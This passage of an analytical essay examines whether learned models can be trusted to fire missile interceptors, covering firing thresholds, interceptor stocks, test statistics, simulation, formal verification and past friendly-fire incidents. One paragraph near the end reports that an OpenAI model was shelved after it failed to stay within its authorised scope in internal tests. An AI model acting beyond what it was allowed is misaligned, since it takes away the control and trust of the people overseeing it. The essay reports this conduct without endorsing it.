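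Missing a real threat has done more harm to Patriot's users than those two wrong shots did. In 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 people. A 1992 government report, quoted by The Register (2004), found that a software problem in the weapons control computer had stopped the local Patriot battery from tracking and intercepting the missile.

### Interceptors needed later

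A shot uses up an interceptor whether or not the target is hostile. If C is the expected loss from not having that interceptor later, the threshold becomes

P > (F + C) / (F + kL)

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the ship will later need this interceptor against another missile that would kill all 300 people. C is then a tenth of 210, or 21 lives. This raises the threshold for a friendly jet from about 1% to 11%, so a 9% alarm no longer justifies a shot.

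Interceptors are now scarce enough for wrong shots to matter. Army Times' *Iran war depleted US Patriot missile stockpiles, creating readiness challenges, experts say* (2026) reports a CSIS estimate that the United States used about 65% of its Patriot interceptors in the war with Iran and has fewer than 1,000 left. Firing once at each of the 1,098 alarms in the example would use them all. Each of the newest Patriot interceptors costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal, but the time it takes to replace them is a bigger problem than the price. The United States received only 172 Patriot interceptors in fiscal year 2026, according to Axios' *Iran war drives multi-year missile defense gap* (2026), and CSIS expects stocks to take three years or more to recover in *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory*. Wrong shots may also leave other countries short of interceptors. Ukraine's president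 wrote to President Trump in May 2026 asking urgently for more.

An enemy can use decoys to make the shortage worse. The United States has 44 ground-based interceptors against intercontinental missiles. According to a study of strategic missile defence by the American Physical Society (2025), the defender would fire four or five of them at each object that might be a warhead. At four per object, a single missile that released ten convincing balloons along with its warhead could use up all 44.

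Firing four at once is reasonable because these interceptors have destroyed their targets in only 11 of 20 tests since 1999. If each shot independently had that 55% chance, at least one of the four would hit about 96% of the time. According to the study, the shots would not be independent if the interceptors shared a design flaw or if the defender could not tell which object was the warhead.

### Five cases compared

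| Case | Share of tracks that are hostile | Loss from a wrong shot | Loss from a missed threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rockets falling on a base | Nearly all | Mainly an interceptor | A few lives per rocket |
| Drone over a base | High in war, low at home | Usually a drone | A few lives |
| Ship under missile attack | High, with other traffic about | 2 lives, or 290 | Up to 300 lives |
| Aircraft in shared airspace | Very low | A crew, or a full airliner | Depends on its target |
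| Rocket boosting over another country | Almost none in peacetime | Few or no lives at once, possibly a war | Possibly a city |

Rockets falling on a base are the easiest case. Hardly anything harmless follows such a path, and nobody is on board, so even weak evidence justifies a shot if there are interceptors to spare. Iron Dome ignores rockets that will land on open ground, which also fits the formula, because when L is zero, firing isn't worthwhile at any probability.

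Drones are harder because a defender's own drones may look much like the enemy's. Gopalaswamy and Dant recall the attack on Tower 22, an American base in Jordan, in January 2024. An attack drone arrived as a friendly one was returning, nobody fired an interceptor, and the attack drone killed three soldiers. Since a friendly drone carries no one, firing at both would have been the better choice if only lives counted. A month earlier, drones had flown over Langley, an air base in Virginia, on 17 consecutive nights. The base detected them but could not establish their purpose, and nobody had the authority to act. Firing is harder to justify over a populated area at home, because a drone there is less likely to be an attacker and its wreckage may land on someone.

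Michael's example of a laser guarding sleeping soldiers is strong partly because a laser doesn't use up interceptors. He described a mistake with such a weapon as "you just missed the drone", but the laser could also hit a helicopter by mistake.

A ship under missile attack should fire at a track when the probability that it is a missile exceeds about 1% or 58%, depending on what else the track might be. Knowing that there is no airliner within 100 km may therefore help the captain more than a better estimate of that probability. Using a threshold near 1% would mean accepting many accidents like the one in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American two-seat jet over the Red Sea.

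Aircraft in shared airspace call for more caution, because real attackers are rare and the defender may have less to lose. Suppose an attack would kill ten people at a missile battery. With k still at 0.7, the threshold is 22% if the track might be a two-seat jet and 98% if it might be an airliner. An aircraft also tends to leave more time than a missile, so a crew can get better evidence by calling it on the radio or asking a fighter pilot to look at it while the interceptor can still reach it.

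### Whether a shot in space is low risk

Michael claimed that the risk was low in the last case. He was more careful in the full podcast, All-In's *Inside the Iran War and the Pentagon's Feud with Anthropic* (2026), where he said that he would accept less risk in a densely populated area and that systems posing a real risk to civilians were not ready. He wants to hit the Chinese missile early because, after the 90 seconds he mentions, it separates and releases its decoys.

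There are good reasons to want that. *Space-based Missile Defense* notes that a missile whose motor is still burning is a larger and more vulnerable target than the warhead it later releases. Hudson Institute's *Space and the Right to Self Defense* adds that interceptors in orbit could reach missiles wherever they were launched. The formula favours Michael too. Suppose a nuclear warhead would kill 100,000 people, so that kL is 70,000. If the rocket is actually launching an unmanned satellite, shooting it down kills nobody, so the threshold for firing is zero. Even if it is carrying three astronauts, the threshold is only about 0.004%.

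But these figures count only the people the shot kills directly. *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (Stein, Lewis and Lair, 2026) calls space-based interceptors the programme's most contentious element. Much of the danger in using them is that it is hard to identify a rocket soon after launch. *Boost-phase defense against intercontinental ballistic missiles*, in Physics Today, notes that it could be a missile or a peaceful space launch.

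The American Physical Society estimates that sensors need about 30 seconds to detect a North Korean solid-fuel missile and another 15 to work out where to send an interceptor. To protect Boston, the interceptor must hit the missile within 145 seconds of the missile's launch. The society therefore assumes that the system fires almost automatically. Frederick Lamb (2026) says in *The "Golden Dome"* that determining whether the rocket really was an intercontinental missile on an attack path would usually take at least 30 more seconds.

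Allowing those 30 seconds for a decision means putting many more interceptors in orbit. The American Physical Society calculates that the United States would need at least 1,600 to stop one such North Korean missile if it left no time to decide. Lamb puts the number at 4,000 for one solid-fuel missile if the system allows 30 seconds to assess it, although the two estimates may also differ in other assumptions. The society expects that machine learning might provide more time by estimating the missile's path sooner, but says that nobody has measured how much time.

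The rarity of real attacks makes the problem worse. In peacetime, almost every large rocket launch is a space mission, a test or a scientific experiment. If one launch in 10,000 were an attack, an alarm from the classifier in the earlier example would be right only about 1% of the time. Advance notice of peaceful launches would help, but it doesn't always reach the people who need it.

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. It climbed to 1,453 km, according to EUCOM, the US military command for Europe. Its flight looked to Russian warning officers like that of a Trident II, a nuclear missile carried by American submarines. Norway had announced the experiment a month earlier, but the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that the notice never reached the officers.

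Historians and officials disagree about how dangerous this was. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects accounts from both countries. A former CIA official called it the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, because President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open and might have ordered an attack. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene the next day. He also says the Russian system is not designed to retaliate against a single missile, and the standard procedure is to wait for nuclear explosions on Russian soil.

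Podvig's account is more convincing, since he spoke to people who knew how the system worked. But even if he is right, trained officers misread a launch that Norway had announced and needed several minutes to correct the mistake. An automatic interceptor system would have had to fire within about a minute. Firing by mistake would have destroyed a scientific instrument, which is much less serious than a nuclear launch. A leader who trusted such a defence might also feel less pressure to retaliate before the facts were clear.

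Interceptors could themselves do harm. The American Physical Society notes that many North Korean missiles would have to be intercepted hundreds of kilometres inside China. The defender might send dozens of interceptors over China, and their final stages, along with any interceptors that missed, would come down in China or Russia. The society concludes that firing by mistake "could be very serious". Even a successful shot may only change where the warhead lands. A North Korean liquid-fuel missile aimed at Los Angeles could still drop its warhead on the Aleutian Islands if the interceptor hit it later than 260 seconds after launch.

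According to Gopalaswamy and Dant, an American official announced in September 2026 that the United States already has weapons in orbit for use against hostile action in space. A Chinese or Russian officer who sees an interceptor leave its orbit may therefore not know whether its target is a missile or a satellite. If the interceptor destroys a Chinese rocket carrying a satellite, the Chinese government has to decide whether this was an error or the start of an attack.

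The formula can include that danger, but only with a guess, because nobody has the evidence to tell whether shooting down a peaceful Chinese rocket would raise the chance of nuclear war by one in 1,000 or one in 100,000. If such a war would kill 100 million people, an increase of one in 1,000 would make F 100,000 lives and raise the threshold to 59%, about the same as for the airliner. With an increase of one in 100,000, the threshold would be 1.4%.

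A missile that gets through could also start a war. If destroying an American city had a 10% chance of starting the same war, L would rise from 100,000 lives to about 10 million, and the threshold would fall from 59% back to 1.4%. Michael, who wants to fire, and his critics, who want to wait, can therefore both cite the risk of nuclear war in support.

His claim is most plausible in a large attack. Hundreds of rockets launched together from known missile bases would almost certainly not be satellite launches, so P would be high and waiting would be very dangerous. A single rocket gives much weaker evidence. But Golden Dome's first stage is due to defend against small attacks, in which the system may have to decide about one rocket at a time.

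## Whether a learned model can be tested well enough to fire

Whether anyone can meet Biltgen's demand for validation or Amodei's demand for reliability depends on how many successful trials they would accept as proof. Validation means showing that a system does what its users need in the conditions where they will use it. Once someone sets a tolerable failure rate, statisticians can calculate the smallest number of trials that could demonstrate it. Missile defence usually requires more flight tests than anyone can afford. Simulation, mathematical proof and limits on what the model may do can each make up part of the shortfall.

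### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each test, and no test affects the next. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. Testers commonly look for the failure rate at which so good a run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If a system passes n tests without a failure, the upper 95% confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3/n when n is large. After 20 such tests, the exact limit is 14%, so a system that fails about one time in seven could still have passed them all by luck. Showing that the failure rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or about 4,700 tests if one of them fails.

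| Tests without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible | Cost at $210 million a test |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | $0.6 billion |
| 20 | 14% | $4.2 billion |
| 300 | 1% | $63 billion |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | $630 billion |

*Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021) lists American tests against long-range targets, and the lowest price in the list is $210 million. For comparison, the projected budget for all of Golden Dome is $180 billion, according to DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026).

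The acceptable failure rate depends on the kind of mistake. The interceptor in the earlier examples already misses 30% of the time, so a model that overlooked 1% of real missiles would lower the share stopped only from 70% to 69.3%. Running 300 tests without a failure would be enough to show that the model overlooks no more than 1%.

The limit on wrong shots must be much stricter, because the model judges so many harmless objects. Patriot had almost 2.5 million possible observations of friendly aircraft in 2003. Keeping the expected number of wrong identifications below one would have required an error rate under one in 2.5 million, and demonstrating that rate would have taken about 7.5 million tests without an error. Nobody could fly that many tests. Recordings of ordinary air traffic are cheap and plentiful, but a thousand radar observations of one airliner are nearly the same test repeated.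 Even so, engineers can measure how often a model mistakes an airliner for a missile far better than they can measure how often it overlooks a missile.

An advocate of automation might reply that a model only has to do better than what it replaces, which is a fair standard and much easier to meet. In 2003, 18% of Patriot's engagements were against friendly aircraft. Sixteen engagements without a wrong shot would show that a new system does better, with the same 5% risk of being fooled by luck. But those engagements would have to happen among as many friendly aircraft as Patriot faced, and no test range can reproduce the 41,000 sorties they flew.

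### What the flight tests have covered

Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) is the American system of 44 interceptors against intercontinental missiles. Lewis and Grego list 19 attempts to hit a target in GMD tests from 1999 to 2019, of which 11 succeeded by the Missile Defense Agency's scoring. Shephard Media's *US successfully tests improved missile defence system* reports another success in December 2023, bringing the total to 12 out of 20. The American Physical Society's figure of 11 out of 20 fits the stricter scoring of the Pentagon's own test office, which counted a glancing blow in 2006 as a miss. With 12 successes in 20 attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 81%.

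Even that range assumes that all 20 tests were of the same system, but the first ten used prototype and substitute parts, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Shielded from Oversight appendix 7* (2016). The newest version of the kill vehicle, the part that steers itself into the warhead, also flew in the 2023 test, according to Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Agency Tests GMD Ability to Engage More Rapidly*. It has succeeded in all three of its tests, but with so few tests, a failure rate of 63% is still plausible. A replacement is already in development, though *ICBM killer passes two key tests ahead of design review, Lockheed says* (Novelly, 2026) reports that motor problems have delayed the new interceptor by 18 months. When it is ready, its count of intercept tests will start from zero.

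Software changes more often than interceptors do. Strictly speaking, a clean test record applies only to the version of a model that was tested, so each new file of weights that Lockheed Martin sends to a ship has no such record when it arrives.

GMD's eight test failures are also weak evidence of how well its software chooses between objects. Two interceptors never left the ground, three kill vehicles failed to separate from their rockets, one had a fault in its sensor's cooling, and two had guidance problems. Lewis and Grego attribute none of the failures to picking the wrong object, but the tests rarely made that choice hard. The balloons were brighter or dimmer than the warhead, and three tests between 2006 and 2008 had no working decoys. In the first successful interception, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to its target, according to CSIS's *Ground-based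 Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*.

A 2019 test came closer to the job a learned model would do. Janes' *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says* reports that one interceptor destroyed the warhead, and a second examined the debris, found no other warhead and selected another object to hit. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a single trial.

*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal year 2025 assessment by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), says GMD can stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures if the full network of sensors supports it. The assessment lists no attempt that year to hit a target with a GMD interceptor. In its first live test of this kind, in June 2025, the new discrimination radar in Alaska tracked a target resembling an intercontinental missile, and GMD simulated the interception.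 Breaking Defense's *Missile Defense Agency's long-range radar tracks ICBM test target for first time* (2025) reports that the Missile Defense Agency had fielded the radar in late 2021 without verifying that it could trigger the interceptors. A learned model for telling warheads from decoys would depend on sensors like this radar, and engineers have very few recordings of realistic targets from it.

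### Why testing alone cannot show extreme reliability

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered software for jobs such as controlling an aircraft, where the usual requirement was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight. A program that met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours between failures. Observing one failure would take more than 1.1 million years with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

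Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also examined two shortcuts. One is to record how the failure rate falls as engineers fix each bug, then extend the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input dropped from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

The other shortcut is to have separate teams write several versions of a program and take the majority answer. If each of three versions fails on one input in a million, and the failures are independent, a majority will fail on about three inputs in a trillion. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million test inputs, versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Several learned models trained on the same few recordings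 are likely to make the same mistakes too, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right than if their mistakes were independent.

Butler and Finelli's figure of a million years of testing should not be applied directly to missile defence, where decisions to fire are rare. A flight control program may make ten decisions a second for hours. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program making one decision a day could be tested to the same standard in 1.3 years, if each test took a tenth of a second. The standard could also be lower, since few people would demand that a decision to fire be wrong only once in a billion times. Testers would still need millions of realistic attacks and a way of knowing the right decision in each.

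Littlewood similarly finds, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that IEC 61508, an international safety standard, recommends statistical testing for the most critical software but recognises that very high reliability is hard to demonstrate that way.

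### What a simulator adds

A simulator can produce thousands of simulated attacks overnight. It calculates a missile's path and the radar echoes or heat that a sensor would pick up, adds noise and decoys, and feeds the result to the software. In hardware-in-the-loop testing, the simulator feeds the result to real military computers, so the test can reveal delays and faulty connections.

Engineers check a simulator by recreating a real flight test in it and comparing its predictions with the sensor recordings. If the two agree closely enough, an independent body may accredit the simulator for a stated use. The comparison supports the simulator's results under similar conditions, but gives much less reason to trust its predictions about a missile that nobody has flown against the system.

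Running more simulations cannot correct a mistake in the simulator. Suppose a model identifies the warhead in a million simulated attacks without an error. The 3/n rule puts its failure rate below three in a million, but only for attacks like the simulated ones. If real balloons cool more slowly than simulated ones, and this makes the model misidentify the warhead in one real attack out of ten, another million runs won't reveal those failures. The problem is worst when engineers train and test the model with the same simulator, because the model learns the simulator's mistakes and then passes tests that contain them.

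DOT&E found several gaps in the simulations of American missile defence. Patriot still had no independently accredited model, and nobody had validated the models of the debris that an interception leaves. The second interceptor had to examine such debris in 2019. The Missile Defense Agency had also sometimes struggled to run its more complex simulations in real time.

Since 2021, DOT&E has warned that adversaries develop new missiles faster than the Missile Defense Agency develops targets and simulations of them. It recommends more work on "parametric" targets, whose features testers can vary methodically. Such targets would be well suited to testing a learned model, because engineers could change a decoy's size, spin and temperature a little at a time and find out where the model starts to fail without knowing in advance which decoy an enemy will build.

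### When war differs from the tests

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. For example, the two-weight formula was trained on much faster missiles, so it gives an attack drone flying at 50 m/s and a height of 50 m a score of only 0.03. The formula might still have passed every test on recorded missiles, because none of them flew so slowly.

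The invented rule would also miss the drone, but anyone could predict that by reading the rule. Testers would find the same failure in a large learned model only if they thought to try a slow target. A small change in the targets can also invalidate a great deal of testing. If 5% of an enemy's missiles are a new type that the model misses half the time, those misses alone amount to 2.5% of all missiles, which is 25 times the 0.1% limit established by 3,000 tests without a miss.

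An enemy can also look for the model's weaknesses. Tests on randomly chosen attacks measure an average, but an enemy who finds the one approach in 1,000 that defeats the model can use it every time. The two-weight formula gives a missile flying at 300 m/s a score of 0.95 at an altitude of 20 m but only 0.08 at 130 m. Flying higher would have a drawback for the attacker, because the ship's radar could detect the missile at about 65 km instead of well under 40 km, giving the crew more time to notice the formula's mistake.

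Steckler reports that China is training soldiers in "counter-AI warfare", which includes corrupting an enemy's data and exploiting weaknesses in its algorithms. Russian and Ukrainian forces already use inflatable and plywood decoys, smokescreens and cloaks that mask body heat. A defender can have its own specialists attack a model before an enemy does, though they may not find the weaknesses an enemy would. Secrecy helps the defender, because an enemy who cannot obtain a copy of the model must learn about it from real attacks, which may be few.

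Opacity makes it harder to decide what to test. The written rule changes its answer at 250 m/s, so a tester can try 249 and 251. A learned model with millions of weights has no such written boundaries. If it gives the right answer at 280 and 320 m/s, it will probably do so at 300, but the tester cannot be certain without trying. Johnson adds that AI systems may fail suddenly and in ways nobody anticipated, with causes that are hard to find.

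Opacity also makes repairs riskier. Engineers usually retrain the model on the cases it got wrong, which changes weights it uses for other cases too. Steckler describes a "seesaw effect" in research on self-driving cars, where fixing one problem creates another. Training on data from crashes, for instance, made cars swerve so aggressively that they crashed more often.

### The clock error at Dhahran

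Written rules can also fail fatally after years of testing. Patriot failed to stop the Scud at Dhahran on 25 February 1991 because of a software error in its clock, as the General Accounting Office, the US Congress's audit agency, explained in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second, and the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. A binary computer cannot store 0.1 exactly, just as nobody can write a third exactly as a decimal, so Patriot stored a number that was about 0.000000095 too small. After the battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error had grown to about 0.34 seconds.

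After detecting a missile, Patriot predicts where it will be next and searches only around that point. The clock error had moved the search area by 687 m. The radar found nothing there, and the software dropped the track.

The mathematician Robert Skeel pointed out in *SIAM News* in 1992 that the error should mostly have cancelled out, because the prediction depends on the difference between two times. But programmers had put a more accurate conversion in some parts of the software and left the old one in others, and this incomplete fix helped cause the failure. The Army also had not expected Patriot to run for so long without a restart. The software was operating in conditions it had not been tested in, much as a learned model does under distribution shift.

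Engineers could still trace this fault to one multiplication. They could calculate that the battery would be unable to track a Scud after about 20 hours, and they could correct the conversion without changing how Patriot identified targets. Israeli forces had reported the drift two weeks before the attack, and the Army released corrected software on 16 February, but it reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. If a learned model had lost the missile, engineers could have retrained it, but they could not have calculated in the same way when it would fail again.

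A learned model would not remove this kind of danger, because it would still depend on ordinary software for its clock and its measurements. The same war showed how hard it can be to tell how well a defence worked, even after real attacks. The Pentagon at first praised Patriot's record highly, but the General Accounting Office found that only 9% of its attempts were reliably successful, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Ballistic Missile Defense Timeline*.

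### Proving what a model will do

In formal verification, engineers specify a property that the model should have, and a program either proves mathematically that it holds for every input in a chosen range or finds an input that breaks it. For the two-weight formula, this takes one calculation. The score rises with speed and falls with height, so among all tracks no faster than 700 m/s and no lower than 300 m, the highest score goes to a track at exactly 700 m/s and 300 m. That score is just under 0.05, which proves that the formula scores every track in this range below 0.05. No number of tests could have established this.

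Larger models need special tools. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a system that tells drones how to turn to avoid other aircraft. One version relied on a table of more than two gigabytes, and researchers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce it in less than three megabytes. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance and heading of the other aircraft, and scores five possible instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. It has 300 artificial neurons between its inputs and outputs, and each one either passes on a positive total (on) or replaces a negative one with zero (off). A verifier may therefore have to check up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off neurons, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

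In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues showed how to rule out most of these combinations without examining them one by one. They proved that 42 of the networks never choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within given ranges of distance and speed. They also found an input that made one network break a different requirement. Some of the proofs took hours of computing.

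The tools have since become much faster. By 2025, the best programs in VNN-COMP, an annual competition, could settle all 186 standard questions about these networks within a limit of about two minutes each. They can also prove limited facts about image classifiers with millions of weights, usually only that small changes to the pixels of one particular picture will not change its label.

For missile defence, stating what to prove may be a bigger obstacle than the size of the network. Engineers could prove that a classifier never labels a slow, climbing track as a missile, because they can express "slow" and "climbing" in numbers. But no formula describes every radar echo a friendly jet can produce, so they could not prove that the classifier never mistakes such a jet for a missile. A proof can also depend on exact arithmetic that real computers do not perform. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed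 in 2020 that rounding errors, which were also the problem at Dhahran, can make a network misclassify an input that a verifier had declared safe.

Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is practical only if engineers design a system with it in mind. For a learned model, this would favour a small network with a few measured inputs over a large one that works on raw radar returns. The small network would be easier to verify, but it might lose the advantage in identifying faint or unfamiliar objects that made a learned model attractive.

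### Limiting and watching the model

Engineers can also put a written rule between the model and the launcher. Suppose the rule lets the model fire only at tracks that are faster than 200 m/s, lower than 300 m and outside airline routes. Engineers can check that rule completely, and it will stop the model from firing at an airliner at cruising height, whatever the model's score. But the rule would allow a shot at the friendly jet at 280 m/s and 50 m, and would block a shot at a missile diving from high altitude. Such rules work best where people can describe how threats differ from harmless objects, as with rockets falling on a base, but a learned model is least necessary in those cases.

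Butler and Finelli's warning about independence also applies here. If the model and the rule each wrongly permit one shot in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both fail on one shot in a million. If half of the model's errors come from bad speed measurements that also cause the rule to fail, both fail on at least one shot in 2,000.

The model's scores can help decide when a person should look at a track. A calibrated model's scores match how often it is right, so 90% of the tracks it scores at 0.9 turn out to be missiles. Engineers can check this against labelled recordings and adjust the scores if they are too high or too low.

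In a method called conformal prediction, engineers run the model on, say, 999 labelled tracks left out of its training, and record the score it gives the correct identity each time. They then find the cut-off that 950 of those scores reach. For a new track, the system lists every identity that scores at least that high. If both "missile" and "friendly jet" are on the list, the system refers the track to an officer. The correct identity will be on the list at least 95% of the time, provided that new tracks come from the same mix as the labelled ones.

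That guarantee is an average over all tracks. If one track in 1,000 is hostile, the list could leave out "missile" for every real missile and still be right 99.9% of the time. Engineers can avoid this by calibrating on missiles separately, but they need at least 19 recorded missiles for a 95% guarantee and 999 for a 99.9% guarantee. The guarantee also fails if the enemy starts using a different missile.

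In shadow operation, the model receives live data alongside the existing system but controls nothing. Engineers compare its answers with those of the crew and the older software, then examine the disagreements. If a model had run this way during all 170 Houthi attacks on US warships that Cooper counted and identified every one correctly, the test would have shown that its miss rate was below 2%. The model would also have classified a vast amount of merchant and airline traffic without endangering anyone.

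This would be better evidence than any simulation, but it would come from one enemy with a limited range of weapons. It would not show how crews behave once they rely on the model, or whether the enemy would change its tactics. Johnson suggests that validation may have to continue while a system is in use, and the Missile Defense Agency already does something similar with its existing systems. According to DOT&E, the agency used its analysis of real attacks in 2025 to improve software and identify features to add to future tests.

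### Small models and general language models

Some of these methods suit a small, purpose-built model much better than a general language model. An ACAS Xu network takes five numbers and chooses one of five instructions, so engineers know every action it could take, although it may still choose the wrong one. A language model accepts any text and can produce any text. Testers can't cover all the ways of describing an attack, and two descriptions of the same attack may get different answers. Today's verification tools also can't prove anything comparable about a model with many billions of weights.

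A surrounding program can restrict the answers a model can give, as one did for GPT-4o mini in Autenrieb and Ostermann's simulation. This blocks unusable answers, but a usable one can still send two interceptors after the wrong missile. Companies also often replace their general-purpose models, and each replacement needs new tests.

Language models that can use software tools may also act outside their instructions. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI found the problem before release but could not make the model reliable in time, even though it had full access to the model and could run tests far more cheaply than a missile programme can.

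Astra's behaviour is poor evidence against a small radar classifier, which can return a wrong score but cannot take any other action. Likewise, a good record for a small classifier would not justify giving a language model control of a launcher. Amodei's doubts about reliability apply most strongly to models like those his own company makes.

### How the Pentagon tests AI weapons

US law requires field tests of weapons under realistic combat conditions. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, also requires these weapons to work as intended against adversaries who adapt and use countermeasures, and it requires new tests if machine learning changes how a system operates. These requirements are sound, but the directive leaves the number of trials and the acceptable failure rate to the officials in charge of each programme. Steckler reports that the Pentagon had to update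 the directive by September 2026.

The Pentagon has since become less able to carry out such a policy, because it made deep cuts to DOT&E's staff and budget in May 2025. Two former directors of testing argued that the cuts risk giving troops "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". In fiscal year 2025, DOT&E's staff observed only 5 of the 22 missile defence test events that the office lists. The cuts can't explain most of this shortfall. The office observed 3 of the 14 events before June and 2 of the 8 afterwards, so it was already short of people or opportunities. In December 2024 it had also rejected the Missile Defense Agency's test plan for lacking resources for future flight tests.

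There is a case for testing less and learning in the field. Ukraine has cut its approval time for new drones from a year or two to as little as two weeks, and its soldiers stop using the ones that fail. Steckler thinks this works for cheap systems that a person still controls. The approach is harder to apply to an expensive interceptor, or to a defence that may get only one chance to stop a missile. Software updates to systems already in service can also go wrong. THAAD failed tests after software upgrades as recently as 2020.

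Golden Dome held its first two large tests in the summer of 2026. ETV Bharat's *Full Mission Success* (2026) quotes Defense Secretary Hegseth, who watched one in June and wrote that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated" incoming drones and cruise missiles. He did not say how many targets there were, whether friendly aircraft were nearby, or whether the system used a learned model. If it stopped ten targets out of ten, a failure rate as high as 26% would still be plausible.

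Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, the programme's deputy head, described more modest aims in August. According to DefenseScoop, he said the tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons, and to put more strain on the test sites with the biggest tests yet held there. He wants the next tests to be "bigger and more complex" and to find out where the system fails. Finding those failures would be more informative than another full success, but the next tests depend on fiscal year 2027 money that Congress had not yet approved.

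## Whether a human operator prevents wrong shots

An operator who has to approve each shot can prevent a wrong one only by noticing the mistake and refusing in time. Biltgen calls people the weak point in missile defence, while Human Rights Watch considers them indispensable. Past incidents give both views some support, because crews have misread the machine when it was right and have also gone along with its errors. Poor communication between crew and machine contributed to most of the mistakes.

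### A correct track and a mistaken crew

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. Aegis tracked the airliner correctly, recording a steady climb along a normal air route and a civilian IFF code. But the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them and gathering speed.

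The crew's belief that the airliner was a military aircraft began with a brief IFF reply in a military code. An operator had pointed the IFF query at the airfield and not moved it to follow the airliner, so the reply probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. A sailor looked for the flight in an airline timetable and missed it. The ship sent radio warnings, but most went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Someone called out that the contact might be a commercial flight, while others kept reporting that it was descending.

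Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about 3 minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing that the aircraft might be a threat. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's inquiry, found that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought stress, fixation on the task and "unconscious distortion of data" had probably played a large part in the mistake, with members of the team making the evidence fit the attack they expected. He did not recommend punishing Rogers, who had relied on what his team told him.

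The displays made this mistake easier to make. Aegis showed the aircraft's position on large screens but its altitude only as a number on a small one, so an operator had to compare successive numbers to tell whether it was climbing. Some analysts also blame a change of track numbers. Two ships had given the airliner different numbers. The network kept one, and the other was reassigned to an American jet that was descending far away. A sailor who looked up the airliner's old number would have read out the jet's data instead.

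Captain David Carlson, on the nearby frigate USS Sides, had already decided that the airliner was no threat. He later wrote that he reacted with disbelief when the Vincennes announced that it would fire, but did not press for a second look.

Biltgen could fairly cite this case. The invented warship rule described earlier fires only at tracks below 60 m, so it would have spared the airliner, but it would also not have fired at a real F-14 at the same height. A rule written to stop F-14s might have covered any aircraft from Bandar Abbas that flew towards the ship and gave no friendly reply. That rule would have fired at the airliner sooner than the ship actually did, killing the same 290 people.

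### A wrong label and a minute to reject it

The Patriot shootings of 2003 began with system errors. On 23 March, a battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq. The system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met every condition for firing in self-defence, and the crew had about a minute to decide. They fired and killed both airmen.

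The British inquiry, published in 2004, found that Patriot's criteria for recognising such missiles were too broad, because they covered weapons from around the world instead of those Iraq was likely to have. The jet's IFF equipment had probably failed. The battery's own communications equipment had not arrived from the United States, so the crew had a poorer picture of the airspace than other units. They had been trained to recognise threats but not false alarms. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed.

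On 2 April another battery's screens showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be ready, intending to prepare for a shot. But the battery was in automatic mode, so Patriot fired as soon as the launchers were ready and killed the pilot of a US Navy Hornet. There were people throughout the chain of command, but none of them made a separate decision to shoot.

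### Unknown contacts on USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, two Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The carrier had sent jets to strike the Houthis the previous evening, and the Houthis had answered with drones and cruise missiles sooner than the Americans expected. The cruiser USS Gettysburg, which ran air defence for the carrier and the ships with it, mistook both jets for cruise missiles.

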